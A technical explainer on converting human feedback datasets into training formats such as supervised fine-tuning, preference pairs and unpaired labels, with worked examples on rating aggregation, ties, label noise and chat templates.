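# Converting human feedback datasets into training formats for language models

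## What feedback records contain and what each training method needs

Companies and researchers collect human feedback to improve language models' answers. People write answers themselves, score a model's answers, pick the better of two, correct a poor one, or press a thumbs-up button in a chat window. A feedback record stores a prompt, one or more responses, and people's judgments of those responses. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including any system message and earlier turns of the conversation. Software documentation often calls the response a completion.

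Training programs can rarely use feedback records without conversion. Each training method computes a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the wanted behaviour on an example, and each loss needs data in a fixed format, such as a single text or a prompt with a better and a worse answer. Much of the conversion is clerical work like renaming columns and joining strings. But whoever converts the records also decides which answer counts as better, what to do when annotators disagree and which judgements to discard. Those decisions usually can't be reconstructed from the finished file.

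### Tokens, losses and masks

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the training text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss, which makes text like the training text more probable. The loss has no term for quality, so the model learns to produce the bad answers in the file as well as the good ones.

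A loss mask marks which tokens count in that average. Developers who train on questions and answers usually want the model to learn to write the answers, not the questions, so they mask the question. Its tokens stay in place as context, but errors in predicting them add nothing to the loss. In PyTorch, the library that most of this software is built on, a masked position by default has the label −100 instead of a token number.

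### The four training methods

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, which produces fluent text but often fails to answer questions. Developers train it further on good answers, using the next-token loss. The method needs complete texts, or prompts with their completions. It cannot use bad answers, so developers discard them.

Reward modelling trains a separate model that outputs a score instead of text. The training data consists of preference pairs, each containing two completions of the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The model learns to score the chosen completion higher than the rejected one. It can then score responses in place of annotators when there are far more than people could read.

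Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method and the classic use of a reward model. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, keeps the policy from drifting too far. PPO needs a supply of prompts, but the policy generates the responses during training. Human judgement influences PPO only through the reward model. Argilla's *Fine-tune LLMs and other language models*, a guide to an open-source tool for collecting feedback, lists a supervised fine-tuned model and a reward model as prerequisites for PPO.

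Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. It raises the probability of the chosen completion relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. According to the DPO paper's abstract, reproduced in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, DPO matched or improved on PPO's response quality in summarisation and single-turn dialogue in its inventors' own experiments, and was much simpler to implement.

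Supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO thus form a sequence. DPO replaces the last two steps but still starts from a supervised model. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the release post for a widely used open-source training library, describes a further shift to methods such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). These methods sample responses during training, as PPO does, but in mathematics or programming the reward often comes from a program that checks the answer instead of a learned reward model. By that release, TRL implemented more than 75 methods. Feedback stored with only the fields one method uses may lack data that a later method needs.

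### What each kind of feedback asserts

A demonstration is an answer that a person writes from scratch. The writer considers it a good answer to the prompt, but it carries no judgment of any other answer. A rating scores one response on a scale, often 1 to 5. The score is absolute in that a 4 should mean the same thing whatever other responses are shown, though it is less certain that it means the same thing from one annotator to the next. A thumbs up or down is a rating with only two values. It converts to an unpaired label, which marks a single completion as good or bad without comparing it to another.

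A choice between two responses records which one the annotator preferred, but not how good either was. An annotator who prefers A to B may think both are excellent or both are useless. A ranking extends the choice to a longer list, so ranking four responses gives six pairwise preferences. It doesn't record how much the responses differ in quality. The top two may be nearly equal and the third much worse.

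A rewrite, in which the annotator edits or replaces a response, adds a new completion to the record. It also adds an implied comparison, since people presumably rewrite an answer to improve it, although the annotator has not scored either version. Comments contain even more information. "Too long, and the second sentence is wrong" is more informative than a 2 out of 5, but none of the four methods can use it directly, so someone must first turn the comment into a label or a corrected answer.

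Argilla 2.0 has question templates for ratings, rankings, single and multiple labels, free text and marked spans of text. A free-text box can hold a demonstration, a rewrite or a comment, and only the wording of the question distinguishes them, so it is worth keeping that wording with the data. The collection form also limits how the data can be used for training. Among the older templates in Argilla's *Create a dataset*, the one for supervised fine-tuning collects a written response to a prompt, while the one for preference modelling presents two responses to compare. The written response alone is enough to train a supervised model but not a reward model.

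### The bread record

The conversions use the invented record below as their shared example. Its prompt is "Why does bread go stale?" Three annotators each rated four responses from 1 to 5.

| Response | Length in tokens | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 120 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 40 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 200 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

One of the annotators also rewrote C. The new version is C2, and it has no rating.

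A and B have the same total, 13, although A is three times as long. All three annotators scored both of them above C. The annotators disagree on D about as much as the scale permits, and reducing such scores to one label is a separate problem. The examples below mostly use A as the chosen completion and C as the rejected one, because all three annotators prefer A to C.

The comparison of A with C is inferred from ratings, since no annotator chose between two responses here. The inference is safe in this case, but it is a first small conversion of the data, made before any file format is involved.

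### The target formats and the trainers that take them

TRL's documentation names each arrangement of data and lists its columns. The table follows Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*. P stands for the text of the bread question, and the other letters stand for the texts of the responses. A plus sign means that the converter joins two texts into one.

| Format | Short example | TRL trainers |
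|---|---|---|
| Full text ("language modeling") | `text`: P + A | SFT; PPO, in tokenised form |
| Prompt-completion | `prompt`: P; `completion`: A | SFT, GKD |
| Prompt-only | `prompt`: P | GRPO, RLOO, Online DPO, Nash-MD, XPO |
| Preference, explicit prompt | `prompt`: P; `chosen`: A; `rejected`: C | DPO, ORPO, CPO; also KTO and BCO |
| Preference, implicit prompt | `chosen`: P + A; `rejected`: P + C | Reward |
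| Unpaired label | `prompt`: P; `completion`: C; `label`: False | KTO, BCO |
| Stepwise labels | `prompt`: P; `completions`: step 1, step 2; `labels`: True, False | PRM |

SFT is supervised fine-tuning. GKD trains a model to match a stronger one. RLOO is a reinforcement learning method close to GRPO. RLOO, Online DPO, Nash-MD and XPO need only prompts because they generate responses during training. ORPO and CPO are related to DPO. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) and BCO learn from single completions marked good or bad. A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps of an answer one at a time.

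Whether the prompt should be explicit or implicit depends on the loss. A reward model scores the prompt and response together, so the RewardTrainer can take two texts that each join the prompt to a response, and Hugging Face recommends this implicit format for it. DPO compares the probabilities of the completions given the prompt, so the software has to know where each completion begins. Hugging Face therefore recommends explicit prompts for DPO.

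PPO takes prompts as input, but the documentation lists its trainer under "tokenized language modeling", meaning text the user has already converted to token numbers. The newer reinforcement learning trainers take the prompt-only format. PPO is also in the experimental part of the library, which Hugging Face doesn't promise to keep stable. The dataset guide listed KTO as experimental too in March 2026, but by August Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* showed it being imported from the main package.

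Most of these formats have two versions, one with plain strings and one with lists of messages, each with a role such as user or assistant. A chat template later converts the messages into one string. Hugging Face uses the word "format" only for the difference between strings and messages, and calls the arrangement of columns a "type".

The bread record can fill every row of the table except the one for stepwise labels. Those labels come from someone who read the answer line by line, but the record's annotators judged whole answers and didn't mark which sentence of C was bad. In Hugging Face's example of stepwise data, the question is whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger, and a faulty answer is split into four steps. The two steps that state the fractional parts as 0.8 and 0.11 are labeled True. The claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.8 and the conclusion drawn from it are labeled False.

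### Why conversion mostly runs one way

Hugging Face also provides a table of the 42 conversions from one of the seven formats to another, with code for the 19 that work. The only two formats that can be converted into each other are preference data with explicit prompts and preference data with implicit prompts.

Deleting C from the bread pair leaves a prompt-completion example, P with A. Joining P and A then produces a full text, while deleting A leaves only P, which is ready for reinforcement learning. Each step discards something or removes a boundary, and no later step can restore it. A full text can't be converted into any other format in the grid, because a program that receives only the joined string has no general way to find where the prompt ended.

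Converting P and A into a preference pair requires a second response and a judgement that it is worse than A. Any language model can write the second response, but the judgement is the part of the data that was expensive to collect. A developer can label the new response as rejected without asking anyone, and may often be right, but the pair then records the developer's assumption rather than an annotator's preference.

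Deleting the column of rejected responses can also change what the data mean. The pair of A and C records only that A is better than C, but the supervised example made from it presents A as worth imitating. That seems fair, since A scored 5, 4 and 4. If D is paired with C instead, D becomes the chosen response because its average is higher, 3 against 2.33. Deleting C then leaves D as an example to imitate, even though one annotator gave this 200-token answer the lowest possible score. The supervised example doesn't show that D was chosen only because it scored higher than C.

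Splitting a pair into unpaired labels adds the claim that the chosen completion is good and the rejected one is bad. Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* describes a function that turns each pair into two rows, labelling the chosen completion True and the rejected one False. Suppose somebody had broken the tie between A and B in favour of B. As a pair, that is a harmless overstatement of a small difference. After the split, A is labelled False, meaning a bad answer, although none of its scores is below 4. The dataset guide warns that both completions in a pair may be good, or both bad, and tells users to make sure that the labels hold in absolute terms, for instance with scores from a reward model. The bread record already has scores from people, provided that the converter has not discarded them. The check has to happen before passing pairs to the KTO trainer, because the trainer splits them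 automatically.

If the two rows from a split pair still share a prompt, anyone can group them to recover the pair. But a set of unpaired labels may not contain two responses to any prompt, and where it does, both may have the same label. If C and D both received a thumbs down, for example, grouping them would not show which was better.

Even the two-way conversion can go wrong when it recovers an implicit prompt. TRL takes the longest beginning that the chosen and rejected texts share. This works well for lists of messages, which TRL compares message by message, but it can include too much when the texts are plain strings. If A and C both opened with "Bread goes stale because", those words would end up in the recovered prompt. This has little effect on a comparison of A with C, since the texts still differ in the same places, but if someone then uses the recovered prompt alone for reinforcement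 learning, the policy starts each answer in the middle of a sentence.

Stepwise labels can also be converted into a single label for the whole answer. Hugging Face's example joins the steps and marks the result True only if every step was True, so the new label doesn't show which step was wrong. The documentation also has code for turning stepwise data into full text, which keeps only examples whose steps are all correct. The output printed beneath that code is a sentence about blue light that concludes "so the sky is green", which the filter would have removed. The mistake is minor because the code is correct, but the printed output would mislead a reader who checked a converted file against it.

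The guide's larger example of information lost in conversion is UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers from several models, judged on several aspects such as helpfulness and honesty. TRL's script converts it to unpaired labels for one model's answers, judged on one aspect, as the suggested dataset name `ultrafeedback-gpt-3.5-turbo-helpfulness` indicates. That may be exactly what a KTO run needs. But anyone who later wants to compare two models' answers to the same prompt has to go back to the original dataset, so it makes sense to keep the original and convert from it each time. Hugging Face also recommends converting before applying a chat template.

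### Argilla's list of tasks

The first generation of Argilla's software included a wrapper called the ArgillaTrainer, which passed feedback records to various training libraries. It required a specific data format for each task, and the user supplied a formatting function that took one record and returned the required strings. The required return values for the language-model tasks are shown below, again using the bread record.

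| Task | Return value | Bread record |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | one text | P + A |
| Reward modelling | chosen text, rejected text | P + A; P + C |
| PPO | one text | P |
| DPO | prompt, chosen text, rejected text | P; A; C |
| Chat completion | for each message: conversation identifier, turn number, role, content | one set of four for P, one for A |

The list also had three older tasks: text classification, question answering and sentence similarity. Argilla had a default conversion for these, which used the names of the relevant fields and questions, but it had none for the five language-model tasks. In a classification record, there is little doubt about which part is the text and which is the label. In a feedback record, the better response may follow from a rating, a ranking or a rewrite, depending on what the project asked its annotators, so the user had to supply a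 function to infer it. The function could also return nothing, to drop a record that annotators had found harmful or poor, or return several pairs where several annotators had written new answers.

Reward models already took two texts, each with the prompt joined to a response, while DPO took three, with the prompt separate, much as TRL recommends now. But the return types gave only limited protection against mistakes. Supervised fine-tuning and PPO both required a plain string, but fine-tuning needed a finished text and PPO needed one that stops where the answer should begin. A function that returned the wrong one would still have had the right type. TRL's separate column names, `text` and `prompt`, at least make the writer of the converter state which is meant.

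One dataset can yield different numbers of training examples for different methods. Argilla's guide converts a curated version of Dolly, a collection of instructions with written answers, into 15,015 texts for supervised fine-tuning, 15,015 prompts for PPO and 2,872 pairs for reward modelling. Every record has an instruction and an answer, so each one yields a text and a prompt, but it yields a pair only if the annotator's version differs from the original. The code treats the newer version as the better one, which is not always a safe assumption.

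Argilla dropped this layer in version 2. In *Introducing the new Argilla SDK for simplifying diverse feedback projects*, Burtenshaw (2024) reported that users liked the flexible feedback datasets but found the growing range of functions hard to learn. The core tasks he listed for the new version were connecting to the server, defining feedback tasks, adding records and retrieving them for later use, but not training. The 2.0.0 entry in Argilla's *Changelog* marks the ArgillaTrainer as deprecated. Argilla's *FAQs* state that Argilla does not train models and refer users to whatever training library they prefer.

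The change left the feedback itself intact. The old feedback datasets needed no migration, and Argilla's *Importing and exporting datasets and records* explains how to export records with the annotators' responses. The exported record is close to the bread record above, and the user still has to write the formatting function. Argilla is unlikely to handle the formatting again, because by April 2026 the project's front page said that its original authors had moved on and that it would receive bug fixes but no new features.

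## Reducing several annotators' judgements to one label

Each response in the bread record has three ratings, but a preference pair or an unpaired label records only one judgement. Converting the record therefore requires combining the ratings, and each of the usual rules for combining them assumes something about why annotators disagree.

### The rules applied to the bread record

Taking the mean assumes that the ratings measure the same underlying quality, with errors that cancel out, that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5, and that annotators use the scale in the same way. The median requires only that the ratings can be ordered, and one extreme rating barely changes it, so it suits projects where an annotator occasionally misreads the task. A majority vote assumes that most annotators are right and the rest are mistaken, and it discards how strongly each of them felt.

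Taking the minimum rating makes sense if a low rating usually comes from an annotator who spotted a fault that the others missed. This is plausible for factual errors, and for safety, where a developer may want the model to refuse whenever any annotator thinks it should. Taking the maximum makes sense if one enthusiastic reader is enough, which may be true for a joke or a poem. Discarding items on which annotators disagree assumes that those items have no reliable label.

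| Rule | A | B | C | D | Lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Mean | 4.33 | 4.33 | 2.33 | 3.00 | C |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | C |
| Majority vote (responses beaten) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Minimum | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | D |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | C |
| Mean, discarding spreads above 2 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 2.33 | discarded | C |

The same ratings make D joint best under the maximum and worst under the minimum. If the converter pairs A, as the preferred response, with the lowest-scoring one, the minimum rejects the 200-token D and A is the shorter answer, while every other rule rejects the 60-token C and A is the longer one. Because the converter applies one rule to the whole file, the choice of rule matters more than it would for a single pair.

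"Majority" can also be defined in more than one way. The table counts how many annotators rated one response above another, and two of the three rated D above C. Another definition uses each response's most common rating, but D's ratings are 1, 5 and 3, so it has no most common one. Sample code in Argilla's old training guide picks at random among equally common labels. Applied to D's ratings, it would put D below C a third of the time and above A and B another third.

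### How HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 combined their ratings

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets average some ratings and discard others. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators rated two responses to each prompt on five attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points on the five-point scale. Each response had 3.41 annotators on average. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best, and dropped the prompt if even those differed by more than 2 points. This cut-off was a compromise, because some differences come from personal preference rather than misunderstanding the task. The team and its vendor excluded about half of all annotations, leaving 10,681 prompts.

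The team measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The weighting makes large gaps between ratings count far more than small ones. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and selected the closest ratings, and to 0.791 after they dropped the remaining wide disagreements.

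Some of that rise would occur whatever caused the disagreement. Under this procedure, D's spread of 4 points would bring in two more annotators. If they gave it 5 and 4, the closest three ratings would be 5, 5 and 4, and D would have the best average in the record, 4.67. If they gave it 1 and 2, the closest three would be 1, 1 and 2, and D would come last with 1.33. Either way, the three remaining ratings agree well, and the finished file doesn't show that the five annotators were split. The 0.791 therefore overstates how much people agree about helpfulness in general.

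In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) released direct comparisons of responses from the same dataset, on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). They left zero off the scale because they wanted annotators to look for small differences rather than stay neutral. Three to five people compared most pairs. The team averaged the three closest scores and rounded the result to a whole number. It dropped the 10% of pairs whose scores were too far apart, then the 22% of the rest whose rounded average was zero. Kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, rose from 0.489 to 0.878, with 7,118 pairs left. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero, so this rule drops a pair for which a majority vote would have chosen response 1.

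The same group later applied much the same procedure on a larger scale. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 40,476 pairs, more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, and a kappa of 0.890. They left pairs that averaged zero out of reward model training but published them, so other users can choose to include them. Their table lists a kappa of 0.878 for the older dataset. The older paper reports that figure after removing pairs that averaged zero, and 0.843 before, so the improvement is probably larger than the table suggests.

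HelpSteer3 also suggests that annotators may not share a scale. Combined scores from one vendor's annotators clustered around "better", while those from the vendor that handled the multilingual prompts clustered around zero. The team suspects that the first vendor trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, though the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

### Why annotators disagree

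Discarding disagreement does little harm if the disagreement is error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined whether it is, using individual annotations from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including HelpSteer2 annotations missing from its original public version. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. For HelpSteer2, the researchers inferred preferences for about 12,000 pairs from the ratings. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

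The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing several causes for each. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, formatting to 20% and 32%, underspecified prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But errors would have to be several times as common for "noise" to be a good description of the disagreements as a whole.

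D, the longest answer, could easily be such a case. The annotator who gave it a 1 may have wanted two sentences, and the one who gave it a 5 may have wanted the chemistry. If so, adding annotators would give a better estimate of how many people like long answers, but it wouldn't reveal D's true quality.

### Keeping the disagreement or settling it

The simplest way to keep disagreement is a soft label, a number between 0 and 1 in place of a verdict. The usual loss for preference pairs comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score r and sets the probability that people prefer i to j at σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. With d for the score difference and z for the label, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use the loss

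−z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d).

With z = 1 this is the ordinary loss, which keeps falling as the difference d grows. Two of three annotators preferred D to C, so z could be 2/3, and the loss is then lowest at d = log 2, about 0.69. This trains the reward model to score D somewhat higher than C, but a larger gap would raise the loss. For A against B, one annotator preferred each response and one called a tie, so z is 0.5 and the loss is lowest when d is zero.

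The method assumes that annotators' labels match, on average, the share of the population that prefers the response. Liu and colleagues call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was one pound off. Unlike the weight of an ox, the correct length for an answer may not exist. Their definition avoids this problem by using the population's preferences instead of a true quality, but it then matters whether the annotators resemble the population. They also suggest telling annotators what the labels mean numerically, for instance that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. In their experiments, finer label scales gave more accurate reward models than binary labels on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

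A soft label still doesn't distinguish indifference from disagreement, since z would be 0.5 whether everyone found A and B equally good or half loved A and half loved B. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a distribution for each response, either as a mean and a variance or as a probability for each of the five ratings. They compared these with Bradley-Terry models trained either on majority labels or on every annotator's label separately. All the models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the evaluation used 500 held-out pairs per dataset. "Detection" in the table is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than one the annotators agreed on, so guessing scores 0.5.

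| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five ratings | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Keeping all the labels did not help a model that outputs only one score. The distributional models detected divisive pairs better than chance, though far from reliably, and were no better at predicting which response an annotator preferred. Using a language model as the judge doesn't preserve the disagreement either. Zhang and colleagues found that on MultiPref, such a judge chose a winner in 73.8% of the divisive pairs and 73.1% of those where annotators agreed.

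Training a separate model for each annotator would keep the most information, but it requires annotator identifiers and many judgements per person. HelpSteer2's 1,000 annotators judged roughly 40 prompts each, and few annotators judged the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on personalised reward models relied on simulated disagreements.

For an ordinary reward model or DPO run, a single label seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, and it fits the standard columns. But the model can end up as confident about matters of taste as about matters of fact. A developer who wants to handle divisive prompts separately, for example by having the model ask what the user wants, needs the individual ratings, which is another reason to keep the original records.

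### Ties

A and B have equal means, but annotators may prefer one of two responses with equal ratings. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness scores were equal. If the project can't collect a direct comparison, it can drop the tied pair, break the tie at random or train with a loss that includes ties.

Dropping pairs with weak preferences or ties is common. Meta collected preferences at four strengths for Llama 3 but trained only on pairs marked "better" or "significantly better". Argilla's *Clean an existing preference dataset* describes re-rating 12,859 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo, which scored about 4,000 of them as ties. Argilla removed those, along with low-scoring answers and questions that overlapped with a mathematics benchmark, and says training on the remaining 5,922 pairs produced a better model. Because Argilla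 made several changes at once, the gain can't be attributed to removing the ties.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one marked as chosen. For summarisation, they identified near-ties with a model already trained by DPO. Adding the tied pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO made the results worse on both tasks, though it kept the policy closer to the reference model.

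Pairs with close scores are sometimes worth keeping. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) kept the third of UltraFeedback in which the responses scored high and close together. Llama-3-8B trained on this subset with SimPO, a method related to DPO, won 25.24% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark, against 17.54% when trained on the full dataset. With DPO, the two results were roughly equal, at 17.73% for the subset and 18.19% for the full dataset. Each pair in the subset still had a winner according to the original labels, so none was a declared tie.

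Breaking ties at random keeps the pair but weakens the scores. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, show why with a model of ties that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. Write λ for eʳ, so that a higher score gives a larger λ. The probabilities are

P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + νλⱼ)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λᵢλⱼ / [(λᵢ + νλⱼ)(λⱼ + νλᵢ)].

The idea is that people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold, log ν. At ν = 1 ties disappear and Bradley-Terry remains. Davidson's model of 1970 instead keeps the ratio of the two win probabilities at λᵢ/λⱼ:

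P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ + 2ν√(λᵢλⱼ))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λᵢλⱼ) / (λᵢ + λⱼ + 2ν√(λᵢλⱼ)).

Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson, so that equally good responses tie half the time. With those values, a score difference of 2 gives the following probabilities.

| Model | Better response wins | Tie | Worse response wins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.88 | 0 | 0.12 |
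| Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

If the Rao-Kupper row is correct, breaking ties at random makes the better response win 83% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those labels would estimate a score difference of 1.61 instead of 2. Random tie-breaking therefore preserves the order of the responses but shrinks the differences between their scores. In a simulation with known scores, Liu, Ge and Zhu confirmed that a model with ties recovered the differences more accurately, although the average advantage was only 0.02 to 0.04.

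A loss with ties minimises −log P(tie) for tied pairs, which pushes the two scores together, and −log P(i beats j) for the rest. When Chen and colleagues built both models into DPO, training on tied pairs no longer made results worse. The results matched those of DPO trained on clear pairs alone, with less drift from the reference model. With the weakest drift penalty they tested, the Rao-Kupper version correctly classified 73.1% of held-out translation pairs as wins or ties, against 60.1% for DPO trained without ties.

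The ties in these experiments came from metrics and models, so they reflect little human indifference. The same is true of Liu, Ge and Zhu's DPO tests, which used two language models to look for ties among more than 160,000 pairs of human preference data. One model identified 847 ties and the other 3,553. Because so few ties would barely affect a full training run, the researchers artificially raised their share. The advantage of the loss with ties grew as that share increased. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses a loss of this kind to train a reward model for generated video, on the grounds that plain Bradley-Terry training often gives tied pairs sizeable score differences.

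### Random label errors and label smoothing

Some labels are mistakes, such as a click on the wrong button. If a share p of people truly prefers a response, and errors reverse each label with probability ε regardless of the texts, the share recorded in the dataset is p + ε(1 − 2p). For a true score difference of 2, reversing 10% of the labels lowers the share from 0.88 to 0.80 and the learned difference to 1.42. Reversing 20% lowers the learned difference to 0.99. The better response still receives most of the labels as long as fewer than half are wrong, but each label is less informative. With 20% reversed, identifying the better response in a close comparison takes nearly three times as many judgements as it would without errors.

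Label smoothing replaces the label 1 with 1 − ε. This is equivalent to using the soft-label loss with the same z for every pair. At ε = 0.1 the loss is lowest at a difference of 2.2, so training no longer increases the difference without limit to fit a single label, which may be wrong. A reversed pair still favours the wrong response, but less strongly. Smoothing doesn't restore the lost differences, and in the example with 10% errors it lowers the learned difference further, from 1.42 to 1.07. It also treats A against C, where the annotators were unanimous, the same as D against C, where they were split.

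Another loss does correct the average. With ℓ(d) for the ordinary loss −log σ(d), it is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(d) − εℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

This loss, averaged over random label reversals, equals the ordinary loss on correct labels. It requires a good estimate of the reversal rate ε, and the division magnifies the effect of each label as ε approaches one half.

Comparisons between real datasets suggest that label quality matters a great deal, but they don't isolate its effect. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that Llama-3-70B reward models trained on three older human-annotated datasets scored below 60% on a hard set of two-way choices, where guessing gives 50%, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. They attribute weak results of this kind to noisy labels. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, which may explain part of the gap.

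Smoothing and the corrected loss both treat errors as random. If hurried annotators tend to choose the longer answer, their errors consistently favor length, and collecting more labels only reinforces the reward model's bias toward longer answers.

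## Turning conversations into tokens with chat templates

After a project selects A as the chosen answer and C as the rejected one, it must convert both to token numbers. Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format, and the training data must use the same format as later conversations with the model. Mistakes at this stage rarely cause an error message. The loss still falls during training, and the problem appears only later, when the model answers badly or doesn't stop generating text.

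### From messages to token numbers

The bread prompt is a list containing one message, with the role "user" and the content "Why does bread go stale?" The chat template, a short program that developers distribute with the model, turns this list into a string and adds markers that show whose message comes next and where it ends. A tokeniser then splits the string into tokens and looks up their numbers. Each marker is a single token with its own number, whereas a long word may take several tokens.

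Hugging Face's examples use the chat template for Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. The template formats the bread prompt in four parts, shown here with invented token numbers.

| Part of the string | Purpose | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| user marker, line break | opens the user's message | 901, 13 |
| Why does bread go stale? | the message itself | 57, 340, 2218, 96, 4071, 8 |
| end-of-turn marker, line break | closes the message | 903, 13 |
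| assistant marker, line break | opens the answer | 902, 13 |

The prompt takes 12 tokens, six of which are the question. For supervised fine-tuning on A, the template would add A's 120 tokens after the last row, followed by another end-of-turn marker.

Other models use different markers, and their templates aren't interchangeable. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building language models, explains that a model learns what its markers mean during training, so another model's template can be wrong for it even if the template looks clear to a person. He distinguishes chat templates from instruction templates, which put the question and answer under ordinary headings such as "Instruction" and "Response". Instruction templates need no special tokens, and many older guides and experiments use them.

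When a chat template produces a string, a user may type the text of a marker, perhaps in a programming question. The tokeniser may then turn that text into the real marker and so end the message too early. Kimi K3, a large open model, has no text template. Instead, a Python program builds the token sequence directly, and the version in vLLM, which is software for running models, keeps the boundaries of the control tokens intact (vLLM, *Kimi K3 Is Here*, 2026). Conversion code that edits the finished string would not work with such a model.

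### The generation prompt

The last row of the table is the generation prompt, which opens the assistant's turn so that the model only has to write the answer. A finished conversation doesn't need one because the assistant's message already includes this opening.

TRL chooses the form based on the type of data. In Hugging Face's example, the question "What color is the sky?" becomes a string that ends with the assistant marker and a line break if it is prompt-only data. If it is full text, the string ends with the end-of-turn marker, a line break and an end-of-text token, because TRL treats the text as complete.

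Using the full-text version as a reinforcement learning prompt would make the policy start generating after an end-of-text token. That token typically separates unrelated documents in pretraining data, so the policy might write about anything, and the reward model would then score the result as an answer to the question about bread. In supervised fine-tuning, the same string teaches the model that a conversation ends after the question, if the loss includes the last tokens. Adding a generation prompt after a finished answer is the opposite mistake, and it teaches the model to start a second answer after each finished one.

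The generation prompt can also be missing when people use the model. The model may then extend the user's question or write the assistant marker itself. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of Kimi K2, an earlier model, in which the software could read only 218 of more than 1,200 potential calls to outside tools. A missing generation prompt was the first of three causes found, so it doesn't explain the whole loss. All three came from how the template and the serving software worked together, not from the training data.

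Some applications supply the first words of an answer for the model to continue. Raschka notes that the string should not contain a new assistant marker after those words, because the assistant's turn is already open.

### Start, end and padding tokens

Many models expect a start token at the beginning of every sequence. Chat templates often add it, and so do many tokenisers. If a converter applies the template and then tokenises the result as ordinary text, the sequence can get two start tokens, and the second is easy to miss in the decoded text. Raschka passes on Hugging Face's advice to let the template function do the tokenising as well, or to stop the tokeniser from adding special tokens in the second step. If a converter tokenises the answer separately, an unwanted start token can also appear between the question and the answer.

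A missing end-of-sequence token does more visible harm. The serving software samples tokens until the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit, and the model learns to produce that token from training examples whose answers end with it. Without such examples, the model may finish its answer and then continue, perhaps with a second answer or an invented user question.

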